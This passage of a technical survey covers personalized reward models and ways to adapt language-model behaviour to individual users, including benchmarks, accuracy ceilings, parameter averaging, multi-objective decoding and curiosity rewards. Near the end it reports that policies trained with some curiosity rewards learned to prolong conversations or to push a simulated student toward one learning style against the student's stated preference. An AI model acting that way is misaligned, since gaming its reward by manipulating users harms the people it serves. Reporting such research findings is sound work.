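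Overfitting to one user is most likely when a method adjusts many parameters on few choices, as the separate reward models in Zhao and colleagues' tests did. PAL and Meta Reward Modeling avoid this by adjusting only a few weights. VPL and Group Preference Optimization adjust no weights for a new user, but they can overfit to the users they were trained on, and may then treat an unusual new user as one of them. They can also fail to learn how users differ. Poddar and colleagues reported that VPL predicted about 75% of choices on their data with two types of users, but it predicted 50% when Wang and colleagues ran it with different language models on their own version of that data.

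## How accurately per-user reward models predict choices

Researchers score a per-user reward model by the share of preference pairs in which it gives the higher reward to the answer the user chose. A pooled reward model's accuracy on the same pairs is a more useful baseline than the 50% expected from random guessing, because a per-user model that can't beat the pooled model isn't worth building. The highest accuracy any model could reach is also a more useful comparison than 50%, and it is below 100% because people don't always make the same choice twice.

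### An ordinary reward model beats the personalized ones

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM users to compare personalized methods on real people's choices. They filtered for personal taste and for disagreement between model judges, and dropped PRISM pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. The Chatbot Arena part has 23 users for training, 19 for tuning and 89 for testing, and the PRISM part has 280, 65 and 378. Each method uses some of a test user's choices to predict the rest.

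These results are for models built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The 95% margins of error are four to six points on Chatbot Arena and one to two points on PRISM.

| Method | Uses the user's past choices? | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | No | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| VPL | Yes | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | Yes | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | Yes | 56.7% | 56.5% |
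| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned pooled reward model | No | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe personas and examples | Yes | 69.7% | 62.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the pooled reward model beat the three earlier personalized methods by more than eleven points.

The comparison is uneven because the pooled model had far more training data. It doesn't need a user's history, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, which included 23,025 training entries from Chatbot Arena. The filtered Arena data contain only 1,338 pairs, and 23 typical users would supply about 235 of them. The pooled model's training data also included the test users' other choices, without identifying which users made them.

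The filters probably also helped the model trained on Arena votes. Ryan and colleagues kept pairs on which judge models disagreed, but people might not have disagreed about them. Suppose the judge models are split over answers with numbered lists, while most Arena visitors like numbered lists. Such a pair passes the filter, and a model trained on thousands of Arena votes can predict the choice correctly without knowing anything about the user.

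A fairer test would keep the training data the same and add only information about the user. The last row of the table comes close. Adding personas and examples raised accuracy by 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 1.6 on PRISM. The reported percentages fit a test set of 284 Arena pairs, so the Arena improvement would be four pairs. This comparison isn't a strong test of personalization, because only 18% of the Arena training entries came with a persona, as the other users had made too few choices.

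Stronger judge models narrow the gap without personalization. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no information about the user, got 68.1% of the Arena pairs right, and SynthesizeMe's prompt lowered this to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues think Google may have tuned its recent models on the public Arena data. On PRISM, the same model scored 56.5% without the prompt and 57.8% with it.

### Later results that change the ranking

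Personalized methods can easily outperform a pooled reward model on simulated users. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on data with two types of user. The pooled model scored 50%, Meta Reward Modeling about 70%, and their own P-TTT about 75%. The two types presumably want opposite things about equally often, so a pooled model has nothing to learn, whereas real people share many tastes. On data with four types of user, the pooled model scored 58%, and P-TTT's lead over it shrank to about six points.

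P-GenRM, the reward model that writes a new persona for each prompt, is better evidence because it beat the pooled baseline on real people's choices. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba ran both on PersonalRewardBench with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one judgment | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 judgments for the user and 8 for neighbors | 75.9% | 68.1% |

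The standard errors are about two points on Chatbot Arena and under one on PRISM. With a single judgment, P-GenRM leads by a little over two standard errors on each dataset. The lead is much clearer with 24 judgments on PRISM.

Some of this lead may not come from knowing the user. P-GenRM imitated o3's judgments and writes out its reasoning before scoring, so it may just be a better judge than the baseline. But knowing the user does seem to help. P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM was 65.3% with one judgment made for the right user, but fell to 57.7% when it used only judgments made for that user's neighbors. Adding the user's past choices and any stated wishes to o3's own prompt also raised its accuracy, from 64.5% to 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and from 56.3% to 63.9% on PRISM.

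A smaller test on PRISM compared different kinds of information about the participant. With no such information, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices. Demographic details raised this to 63.3%, and the participant's written instructions for an AI model raised it to 64.2%. Combining those instructions with an inferred persona and the participant's slider ratings gave 66.2%, only 3.8 points higher than with no information.

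P-GenRM does not appear to fail on unusual users, at least when users are grouped by its own clusters. When Zhang and colleagues gave each persona group in PRISM equal weight, accuracy was 65.2%, almost the same as the ordinary average, although it ranged from 58% to 75% across groups.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one evaluator's judgments and had them predict that evaluator's labels on new pairs. The models did much better than random guessing, which gets a third right with three possible labels, but not significantly better than a baseline that always guesses the evaluator's most common label.

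### Answers that satisfy or violate a rubric

Personalized RewardBench, a different test with a similar name, is built on LaMP-QA's 2,830 test questions and their rubrics. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write a pair of answers for each rubric, one that follows it and one that avoids it. The pairs are meant to differ in how well they suit the person asking, but not in general quality.

Five people divided up the 5,660 answers and rated each from 1 to 5. If a rater found a problem, the model rewrote the answer using the rater's comments, and a sixth person checked the result. This happened for 156 questions in the first round and 26 in the second. The chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 in each subject area for how well they covered the asker's points, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

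The highest accuracy in the main comparison was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It averaged 74.8% over all the questions. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that leading models struggle with personalization. But they scored most models without the user's profile, because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use one. A model can't personalize without information about the user, so these models' scores mainly measure how far the user's wishes overlap with what people generally want.

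The rejected answers were also of somewhat lower general quality. Their average ratings for factuality, relevance and helpfulness ranged from 4.30 to 4.72, compared with 4.89 to 4.99 for the chosen answers. Ma and colleagues reasonably treat both sets as high quality, but even a small difference can help predict choices if it usually favors the chosen answer. Suppose a model gets every pair right where general quality determines the choice and guesses at random on the rest. An accuracy of 74.8% would then mean that general quality determines the choice in about half the pairs.

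Style also gives some clues about which answer a user chose. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. The reward models don't seem to depend on such clues, since their accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points when another model paraphrased the answers.

Scores are about 75% without information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% when Ma and colleagues gave it the rubric of the asker's actual points. A personalized model has to close this gap using the asker's history. Putting the raw history into the prompt generally made ordinary reward models less accurate. Adding a planner that predicts the rubric, as in LaMP-QA, recovered the loss and often gave a small gain.

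Ma and colleagues also trained versions of five methods, including VPL and PAL, on Chatbot Arena data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding a summary of the user improved 12 of 15 results. But a 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model without the summary was the most accurate of these trained models in all three subject areas, at 69% to 71%.

A small change would make the benchmark a purer test of personalization. Each question would come from two people who wanted opposite things from the answer, so the answer chosen for one would be the answer rejected for the other. A model that ignored the user would then score exactly 50%, however good its general judgment.

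### When outsiders judge what suits a user

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people rate personalized answers directly. They used a language model to extract facts about users from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Five models then answered new prompts twice, once without the facts and once with the ones human annotators considered relevant. Three annotators rated the personalized answer against the generic one on a five-point scale, giving 1,101 ratings.

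The researchers compared these ratings with model scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3. Among prompted judges, Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.38, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.36 and GPT-5.4 0.31, while two smaller open models reached only 0.18 and 0.11.

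These numbers look poor, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. The models' scores were compared with the average of three annotators, which is steadier than one person's ratings. If r is the correlation between any two people, then a fourth person's ratings would correlate with the average of the three at about

r / √((1 + 2r) / 3) = 0.325 / √0.55 = 0.44

A perfect model of what the annotators have in common would reach about 0.77. Both figures are approximate because the calculations treat rank correlations as ordinary ones. The best judges were therefore somewhat worse than an extra human annotator and could still improve considerably.

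The annotators also didn't know the users. They had to imagine what each user would want, based on a list of facts such as "a programmer" or "interested in earthquake information". A model could therefore predict the annotators' ratings perfectly and still be wrong about what the user wants. Zhang, Liu and August say that ideally users would do the rating themselves.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected preferences from the users themselves. Its 87 participants built profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and recent events in their lives. They then compared two answers to questions they had previously asked, one written with access to the profile and one without. On the 291 pairs where the participant found one answer much better, always picking the answer written without the profile would be right 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 as a judge was right 58.1% of the time, and a standard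 reward model was right 58.8% of the time without the profile and 52.9% with it.

A model with learned weights on about a dozen criteria scored 72.8% on participants whose choices it had not trained on. The weights are the same for everyone, so the profile is the model's only source of information about the user. The two largest weights favored more headings and greater length. The model scored 67.0% with only the criteria that don't require the profile, and 62.5% with only those that do. Shared tastes explain much of what the model can predict, but knowing about the user improves its predictions.

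### How often people repeat their own choices

Ten of these participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

We can use the repeat rate to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. Suppose a person picks their usual favorite in a pair with probability p, and each choice is independent of the last. They choose the favorite twice with probability p² and the other answer twice with probability (1 − p)², so

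repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

If people pick their favorite with the same probability on every pair, a repeat rate of 68% means that probability is 0.8, so a model that knew every favorite would be right 80% of the time. But people may be certain about some pairs and indifferent about the rest. If they always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, the repeat rate is still 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%, but the best possible model would be right only 68% of the time. Any other mixture with the same repeat rate gives a ceiling between 68% and 80%.

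For the pairs with strong preferences, the same calculation gives an accuracy ceiling between 74% and 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly describes its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%, but the model could still be up to twelve points below the ceiling.

These ceilings are rough. The 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is about eleven points either way, and more if some of the ten participants were much more consistent than others. Participants may also have raised the repeat rate by remembering their first choice, or lowered it by answering "about the same" the second time.

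Agreement between different people sets a different limit. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the judgments, and its own model reached 65.7%. But a model can agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. The three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If they split two to one on the rest, always siding with the majority would match about 86% of their individual judgments. (This is a little generous, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority.)

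Personalization depends on how much more often people agree with themselves than with others. In the population split 60 to 40 between concise and detailed answers, each person picks their favorite 88% of the time, so they repeat their choices 79% of the time. Two random people agree only 51% of the time. A per-user model can exploit this large difference. If people agreed with others as often as with themselves, the remaining errors would be noise, and no information about the user would remove them. None of these studies measured both rates on the same pairs, so we don't know how much personalization could improve predictions on real data.

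### Why better predictions may not mean better answers

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however much it matters to the user. Suppose a user compares ten pairs of answers, nine with a reward gap of 0.2 and one with a gap of 5. A model that gets only the large-gap pair wrong is 90% accurate but loses the user 5 units of reward, while a model that gets three of the small-gap pairs wrong is 70% accurate and loses the user only 0.6.

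The test pairs also contain answers that someone else has already written. In practice, a reward model has to pick the best of many new answers, and small errors that hardly affect test accuracy can matter a great deal there.

Ma and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of the answers it helps produce. They used each of six ordinary reward models both to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model and to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Another model graded the final answers against the asker's rubric. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. On the Chatbot Arena and PRISM parts of PersonalRewardBench, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14.

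The evidence from Ma and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The most accurate model came first in both uses, but the least accurate one came second. The training also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, which makes over-optimization more likely, and some policies ended up worse than before training. None of the six reward models was given the user's profile, so the experiment couldn't test whether better predictions about individuals lead to better answers for them.

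A system can also learn correct facts about a user and use them badly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the model had ordinary instructions to use relevant memories, participants preferred the answer written with their profile in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer written without it in 41.9%. The researchers selected pairs in which the profile made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Zhang, Liu and August found that annotators rated 54.6% of personalized answers no better than the generic ones.

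Automatic judges can miss this failure. On the five-point scale, where 3 means no preference, human ratings averaged 3.2, while the five model judges' averages ranged from 3.4 to 4.0. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which studies personalized research reports, uses simulated users and model judges as "necessary but insufficient" checks before turning to real users.

Even an imperfect predictor could help a system decide when to personalize. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. A system could write both a generic and a personalized answer, and show the personalized one only when the model is confident that the user will prefer it. The study didn't test this on users, and some would get the generic answer when they would have preferred the personalized one.

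## Turning personal preferences into model behaviour

A per-user reward model can rank answers for a user but can't write them, so developers still have to make the policy produce answers that score well. Training a separate policy on each user's reward would take millions of training runs for a service with millions of users. Most researchers therefore look for ways to train once, or a few times, and then adjust the result to each user.

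Much of this work assumes a short list of objectives, such as helpfulness and humor, with a reward model for each. A user's preferences are then a set of weights on the objectives, usually nonnegative and adding up to one, and the policy should maximize the weighted sum of the rewards. Even with only three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, training a separate policy for each set of weights would take 66 runs.

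### Averaging the parameters of several models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cover all the mixtures with one training run per objective. They train one policy on each reward, all starting from the same model, and then average the policies' parameters:

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Nθ_N

Here θᵢ is the full list of parameters of the policy trained on objective i, and wᵢ is the user's weight on that objective. Suppose a user puts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on answers that are easy to understand, concise and friendly. One parameter was 0.50 in the original model, and training moved it to 0.56, 0.47 and 0.53 in the three policies. The averaged model uses

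0.5 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 0.53 = 0.527

Averaging every parameter in this way gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. If the user's weights change, the averages must be recalculated, but no new training is needed.

Averaging gives exactly the same model as training on the weighted reward if each reward falls with the square of the distance from its own best parameters, at the same rate for every objective. The weighted reward then peaks at the weighted average of those best parameters. Rame and colleagues prove that averaging is close to optimal for a somewhat wider class of quadratic rewards. A quadratic is a reasonable approximation when the policies' parameters stay close together, as they tend to when training starts from the same pretrained model. Averaging does not work for networks trained from scratch.

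Averaging can give the wrong mixture if the rewards fall at different rates away from their best values. For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, with a humor reward of −θ² and a helpfulness reward of −9(θ − 1)². With equal weights, the weighted reward peaks at θ = 0.9, because moving a given distance from the best value lowers the helpfulness reward nine times as much as the humor reward. Averaging the two best values, 0 and 1, gives 0.5. To get the model at 0.9, a user who wants equal weights would have to ask for 90% helpfulness. Rame and colleagues suggest either using the user's weights directly or trying several averages on sample prompts and keeping the one that scores best on the user's reward.

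In tests with LLaMA-7B, averaging two policies gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as training a new policy for each mixture. Each method's score was the gap between its results and an ideal point, so lower was better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the same formula to preferences that conflict between users. A user makes three choices, between answers for a schoolchild and answers for a PhD student, between concise and thorough answers, and between a friendly and an unfriendly style, which gives eight combinations. Jang and colleagues trained six policies, one for each preference, and averaged the three that a user had picked. Ten such choices would give 1,024 combinations but need only 20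 policies.

They compared averaging with a single policy trained on all eight combinations of wishes, with the wishes written in its prompt. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the averaged policies won 55.2% of their comparisons across all rival methods, and the single policy won 52.5%. When 24 crowdworkers judged them, the single policy led by 58.7% to 55.3%. The human result is better evidence, since GPT-4 had also labeled the training data. Averaging therefore seems to lose some quality, but it lets developers add a new wish without retraining everything. Each wish was either fully on or off, so the tests don't show whether averaging also works for wishes of varying strength.

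### Combining next-token probabilities

Multi-objective decoding also trains one policy per objective, but combines their predictions instead of their parameters. In Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, every policy reads the prompt and the answer so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. The program multiplies these probabilities together, after raising each one to the power of the user's weight:

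score of a token = P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × … × P_N^w_N

The method adds the token with the highest score to the answer, then repeats. For example, a policy trained for helpfulness might give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while one trained for humor gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the scores are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.24, so the middle token is chosen although neither policy gives it the highest probability. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the scores are 0.42, 0.30 and 0.14, so the first token is chosen.

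The rule follows from the form of an optimally trained policy, which multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. Raising each such policy to its weight and multiplying them gives

original probability × e^((w₁r₁ + … + w_Nr_N)/β)

apart from the rescaling. This is the best policy for the weighted reward. The result is exact for the probabilities of whole answers, if training found the best policy for each objective and used the same β. Choosing one token at a time is an approximation, because the best first token doesn't always lead to the best answer.

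Shi and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters of separate policies may not produce the best policy for a mixture of objectives, whatever weights are used. In their test with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging. Decoding did worse than training on the weighted reward when balancing harmlessness and humor.

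The disadvantage is that three objectives require three policies in memory and three predictions for every token. Developers can save memory by storing the policies as low-rank adapters on one shared model, but each token still requires three predictions. On the other hand, the policies can differ in size, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. The weights can also be negative, which lets a user steer away from an objective.

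A user vector from LoRe would fit this formula directly, because its weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Each policy would have to correspond to one of LoRe's learned features, so ten features would require ten policies.

### Putting scores or weights in the prompt

A single model can also serve every mixture of preferences if the prompt specifies the mixture and the model learns to follow it. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) take ordinary prompts and answers, score each answer with several reward models, and write the scores into the prompt. They then train the model to produce each answer given the new prompt. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns from them what low scores mean. To get a helpful answer, a developer writes a high helpfulness score in the prompt.

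The model has learned from scores, so the program has to turn the user's weights into target scores. Yang and colleagues' rule for two objectives asks for the maximum score on any objective with a weight of at least 0.5, and for a lower score on the other:

target = lowest score + 2 × weight × (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose both scores run from −2 to 2, and a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and humor a weight of 0.3. The prompt then sets a target of 2 for helpfulness and −2 + 2 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.4 for humor. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same helpfulness target and a humor target of −1.2. A simpler rule that scales each target with its weight gave worse results, presumably because it sets mediocre targets for both objectives when the user cares about both.

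Few of the original answers score highly on everything, so the researchers had the model generate new answers with ambitious targets, threw out those that scored poorly, and trained on the rest. The whole process, including two rounds of this, took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for training two policies for averaging and 1,477 for training five separate policies on weighted rewards.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the reward weights in the prompt and trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy is trained to maximize the weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty when its average rewards are too far from the weights. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are therefore also targets for the two average rewards. This creates an incentive to respond to every change in the weights, but the meaning of the targets depends on the scale of the reward models.

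| Method | Policies to train | Predictions per token | How the user's weights enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | One per mixture | 1 | In the training reward |
| Averaged parameters | One per objective | 1 | In the average |
| Multi-objective decoding | One per objective | One per objective | In the combined probabilities |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 1 | As target scores in the prompt |
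| *One Model for All* | 1 | 1 | As numbers in the prompt |

### How closely behaviour follows the request

He and colleagues tested whether putting a higher weight on an objective reliably produces more of it. They ran each method at several weight settings, ranked the results by the balance of the two average rewards, and compared this ranking with the order of the requested weights. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

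| Method | Humor and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| *One Model for All* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averaged parameters | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 0.91 |

These are good results. Eleven settings give 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.78 means that six pairs were in the wrong order. Separate training had only five settings, which makes a perfect score easier to get. But tau measures only the order of the results, not the distance between them. A method could score 1.00 by making answers very slightly funnier at each step. The average distance between results at different settings was 1.52 for *One Model for All* and 1.01 for averaged parameters, so the two methods gave users quite different amounts of control despite nearly equal tau values. All the results are reward model scores averaged over many prompts, and a user reading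 one answer might not notice the difference between weights of 0.6 and 0.7.

Most people will ask for what they want in words. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ordinary language models respond to requests such as "make this slightly more formal". The models rewrote each of 64 texts in response to 32 different requests. Fixed formulas measured four properties of each text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request called for changes in three of these properties.

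The researchers separated two kinds of error. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises both by 0.3.

- Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction as a share of the requested change. Here it is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The side effect is the unrequested change as a share of the total movement. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 in all, so the side effect is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

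The actual results were close to this example. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest median side effect of the models in the main comparison, at 0.718. Larger models were better calibrated than small ones, but hardly better at leaving other properties unchanged. Harder texts are usually more formal, and the models tended to change difficulty and formality together. Llama 3.3 made larger errors when a request went against this pattern, such as asking for harder but less formal text. Telling the models to change nothing else did not solve the problem.

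Reinforcement learning made a small Llama model better at following requests to change either the difficulty or the formality of a text. Its average miscalibration fell from 0.99 to 0.29, while its average side effect rose from 0.15 to 0.16. The side-effect comparison is slightly biased against the trained model because, before training, the model copied the original text in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects by ignoring the request.

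These models are from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may well do better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control still weakens as a request becomes more specific. It tested one property at a time, so it doesn't show how well models handle mixtures.

For personalization, side effects matter more than calibration. A user who gets slightly too much of what they asked for can ask for less. But if a request for simpler language also makes answers less formal, the user may reject them for being too informal, and a reward model trained on that choice could learn that the user dislikes simple language.

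### Giving the policy a user vector or examples

Weights on a fixed list of objectives can't express a wish that isn't on the list. Personalized RLHF instead gives the policy a learned user vector. A small network turns the vector into a few extra embeddings and places them before the prompt, so the policy processes them along with the words. Training uses the usual objective, but with each user's own reward:

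maximize: average over users of [reward for user u − β × KL(policy given u, original model)]

One policy then serves everyone, and a new user needs only a vector. Someone with no history can start with a generic one.

The policy may learn to ignore the vector, much as VPL's decoder can ignore z. How much it gains by using the vector depends on how evenly users are divided. In the 60/40 population, giving each user their favorite answer raises average satisfaction from 57.6% to 88%. If 95% of users preferred the concise answer, always giving it would yield an average of 84.2%. Learning what the other 5% want would then raise the average by at most 3.8 points, although those users would gain 76 points each.

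Few-shot preference optimization replaces the vector with examples. The prompt contains several of a user's past preference pairs, followed by a new question. Training then uses direct preference optimization, in which the reward of an answer is implicit in how much training has changed its probability:

implicit reward = log(probability under the policy / probability under the original model)

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected))

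If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap in implicit reward is log 4, or 1.39, before multiplying by β. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. Both probabilities depend on the examples in the prompt, so the policy can lower its loss by inferring what each user likes. This requires choices from far more users than the public datasets contain, so developers train on synthetic users and hope that the skill transfers to real people. PReF's features did transfer, but the label-swapping results of Wang and colleagues are a reason for caution. The label-swapping test would also work on a policy.

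Preference pairs are also scarce for people's own writing. An email archive has one version of each email, with no rejected alternative. Developers can have the model write several candidates and pair a good one with a bad one, often the most and least probable under the model. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, point out that a probable text isn't necessarily in the user's style. The training loss can therefore improve while the personalized writing gets worse.

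They analyze how much a single training step on a pair improves the user's satisfaction, q. At the start of training the improvement is approximately

constant × (q of the chosen text − q of the rejected text)

so developers should pick pairs with a large gap in q. This assumes that different texts pull the model's parameters in unrelated directions. It also requires a trustworthy measure of q. Jin and colleagues allow for human ratings, automatic judges or word overlap with the user's real text, and the last of these can easily miss what makes a style personal.

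### One adapter per user

A developer can also train separate parameters for each user. A low-rank adapter makes this practical because it adds only two thin matrices to each large matrix it modifies. For example, a model with about 7 billion parameters might have 32 layers that each represent a token as 4,096 numbers. Adapting one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8 takes 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters. Adapting two such matrices in every layer takes 4.2 million, or about 0.06% of the model's total.

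At two bytes per parameter, one adapter takes 8.4 megabytes and a million users' adapters take 8.4 terabytes. A million user vectors of eight numbers each would take 16 megabytes. Storing the adapters is affordable, but using them is harder. A processor with 40 gigabytes of free memory holds about 4,800 adapters, so the system has to fetch most users' adapters from slower storage when those users send a message. Each adapter also works only with the model it was trained on, so the company has to retrain every adapter when it releases a new model.

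Jin and colleagues mention two drawbacks of per-user adapters, storage and overfitting. Overfitting is probably the more serious, because a few dozen comparisons from one user are very little data for 4.2 million parameters. Averaging a few shared adapters with personal weights avoids this problem, because it leaves only those few weights to learn for each user.

### Steering with a reward during writing

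The remaining option is to leave the policy unchanged and use the per-user reward while it writes. Best-of-n sampling does this with complete answers. Guided decoding does it at every token:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward of the token / β)

Suppose the model gives a 20% chance to a word that would begin a short answer and an 80% chance to one that would begin a long answer. If this user's reward is 2 higher for the word that begins the short answer, and β is 1, the chance of the short answer rises to 65%.

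The difficulty is that reward models learn from complete answers, and may score half a sentence badly. Developers can train a reward model for single tokens, but they need a new one whenever a new objective appears. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, avoid this by getting the reward from the language model itself. They run it twice, with and without an instruction such as "use concise language", and compare the probabilities:

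reward of a token = β × log(probability with the instruction / probability without it)

A word whose probability rises from 10% to 30% gets a reward of 1.10 × β. The user supplies the instructions and their weights, so the method doesn't learn preferences from choices.

MATO also changes the weights as it writes, to help objectives that the answer has neglected so far:

new weight ∝ requested weight × e^(−reward collected so far / τ)

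Changing the weights partway through an answer can conflict with the user's request. Suppose a user puts 0.7 on concision and 0.3 on friendliness, and halfway through the answer these objectives have collected rewards of 3 and 1. With τ at 2, the new weights are 0.46 and 0.54, so friendliness now counts for more. With τ at 20, they are 0.68 and 0.32. By choosing τ, a developer decides whether the weights describe the effort put into each objective or how much of each the answer should contain.

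Luo and colleagues tested 945 questions, each with four equally weighted wishes, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer met all four. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 34% of the time without being told the wishes, 66% when they were in the prompt and 73% with MATO. For a Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 43%, 70% and 75%. Most of the benefit came from putting the wishes in the prompt. MATO added another five to seven points, but it needs six predictions for every token: one for each wish, one for all four together and one with none.

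### A reward for learning about the user

All these methods need to know something about the user before they write. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, train a policy to find out during the conversation. A separate language model reads the conversation after each exchange and estimates the probability of each possible type of user. During training, the program knows the true type and pays the policy for improving the estimate:

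curiosity reward = probability of the true type after the exchange − probability before it

Suppose a teaching assistant starts with a 50% chance for each of two learning styles. It asks the student which one they prefer, and the probability of the true style rises to 80%. The assistant receives a bonus of 0.3 for this increase, even though it hasn't taught the student anything. The program multiplies the bonus by nine and adds it to the ordinary reward, which arrives only at the end of the conversation.

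The policy is rewarded for the change in probability after each exchange, so its total reward is the final probability minus the initial one, however long the conversation lasts. If it were instead rewarded for the excess over 50% after every exchange, a policy that reached 80% at once would receive a total of 3 over ten exchanges and 6 over twenty, so prolonging the conversation would increase its reward. Wan and colleagues observed that policies trained with this alternative reward learned to prolong conversations, and their quality suffered.

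Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best and only makes that policy easier to learn. But the theorem applies to interactions that go on indefinitely, in which later rewards count for less. If the bonus stops when the conversation ends, a policy gets more total reward by finishing with a better estimate. The bonus may therefore encourage questions that wouldn't be worth asking under the original reward.

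In the main test, a small language model simulated a student with one of two learning styles. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the conversations with those of a policy trained without the bonus.

| Reward after each exchange | Wins on personalization | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 75% | 40% |
| Rise in the logarithm of the probability | 74% | 58% |
| Probability itself | 63% | 41% |

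Only the logarithmic version improved both. It gives a larger reward for moving away from a confident mistake. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% is rewarded as much as one from 40% to 80%. No comparable result exists for a second task, in which an assistant recommends exercise to users with 20 attributes. The 88% success rate on that task came from a scripted agent that the researchers wrote to check that the task was possible.

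Another version rewarded the policy when its estimate became more certain, whether or not it was right. This policy learned to push students toward one style. In one conversation, the teacher kept insisting on hands-on activities even though the student had said they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". It makes sense under that reward, since a student who goes along with the teacher is easier to classify. Rewarding accuracy removes the incentive in training, where the student's true type is known and fixed. Real people have no such label, and a system that checks its guesses against a user's later behaviour could again be rewarded for influencing that behaviour.

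### What deployed assistants use

Commercial assistants in 2026 personalize mostly through text. Users can write standing instructions, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also have a memory feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. All users share the same policy, and only the text it receives differs. This approach is inexpensive, still works when the model is replaced, and lets users read, correct and delete what the system has stored.

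According to OpenAI's documentation, as described in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT stores preferences, recurring tasks and other facts that may be useful later. Such a feature doesn't need a reward model or a set of learned weights for each user. Companies may still use either one elsewhere in their systems, and outsiders would have trouble telling from the answers alone.

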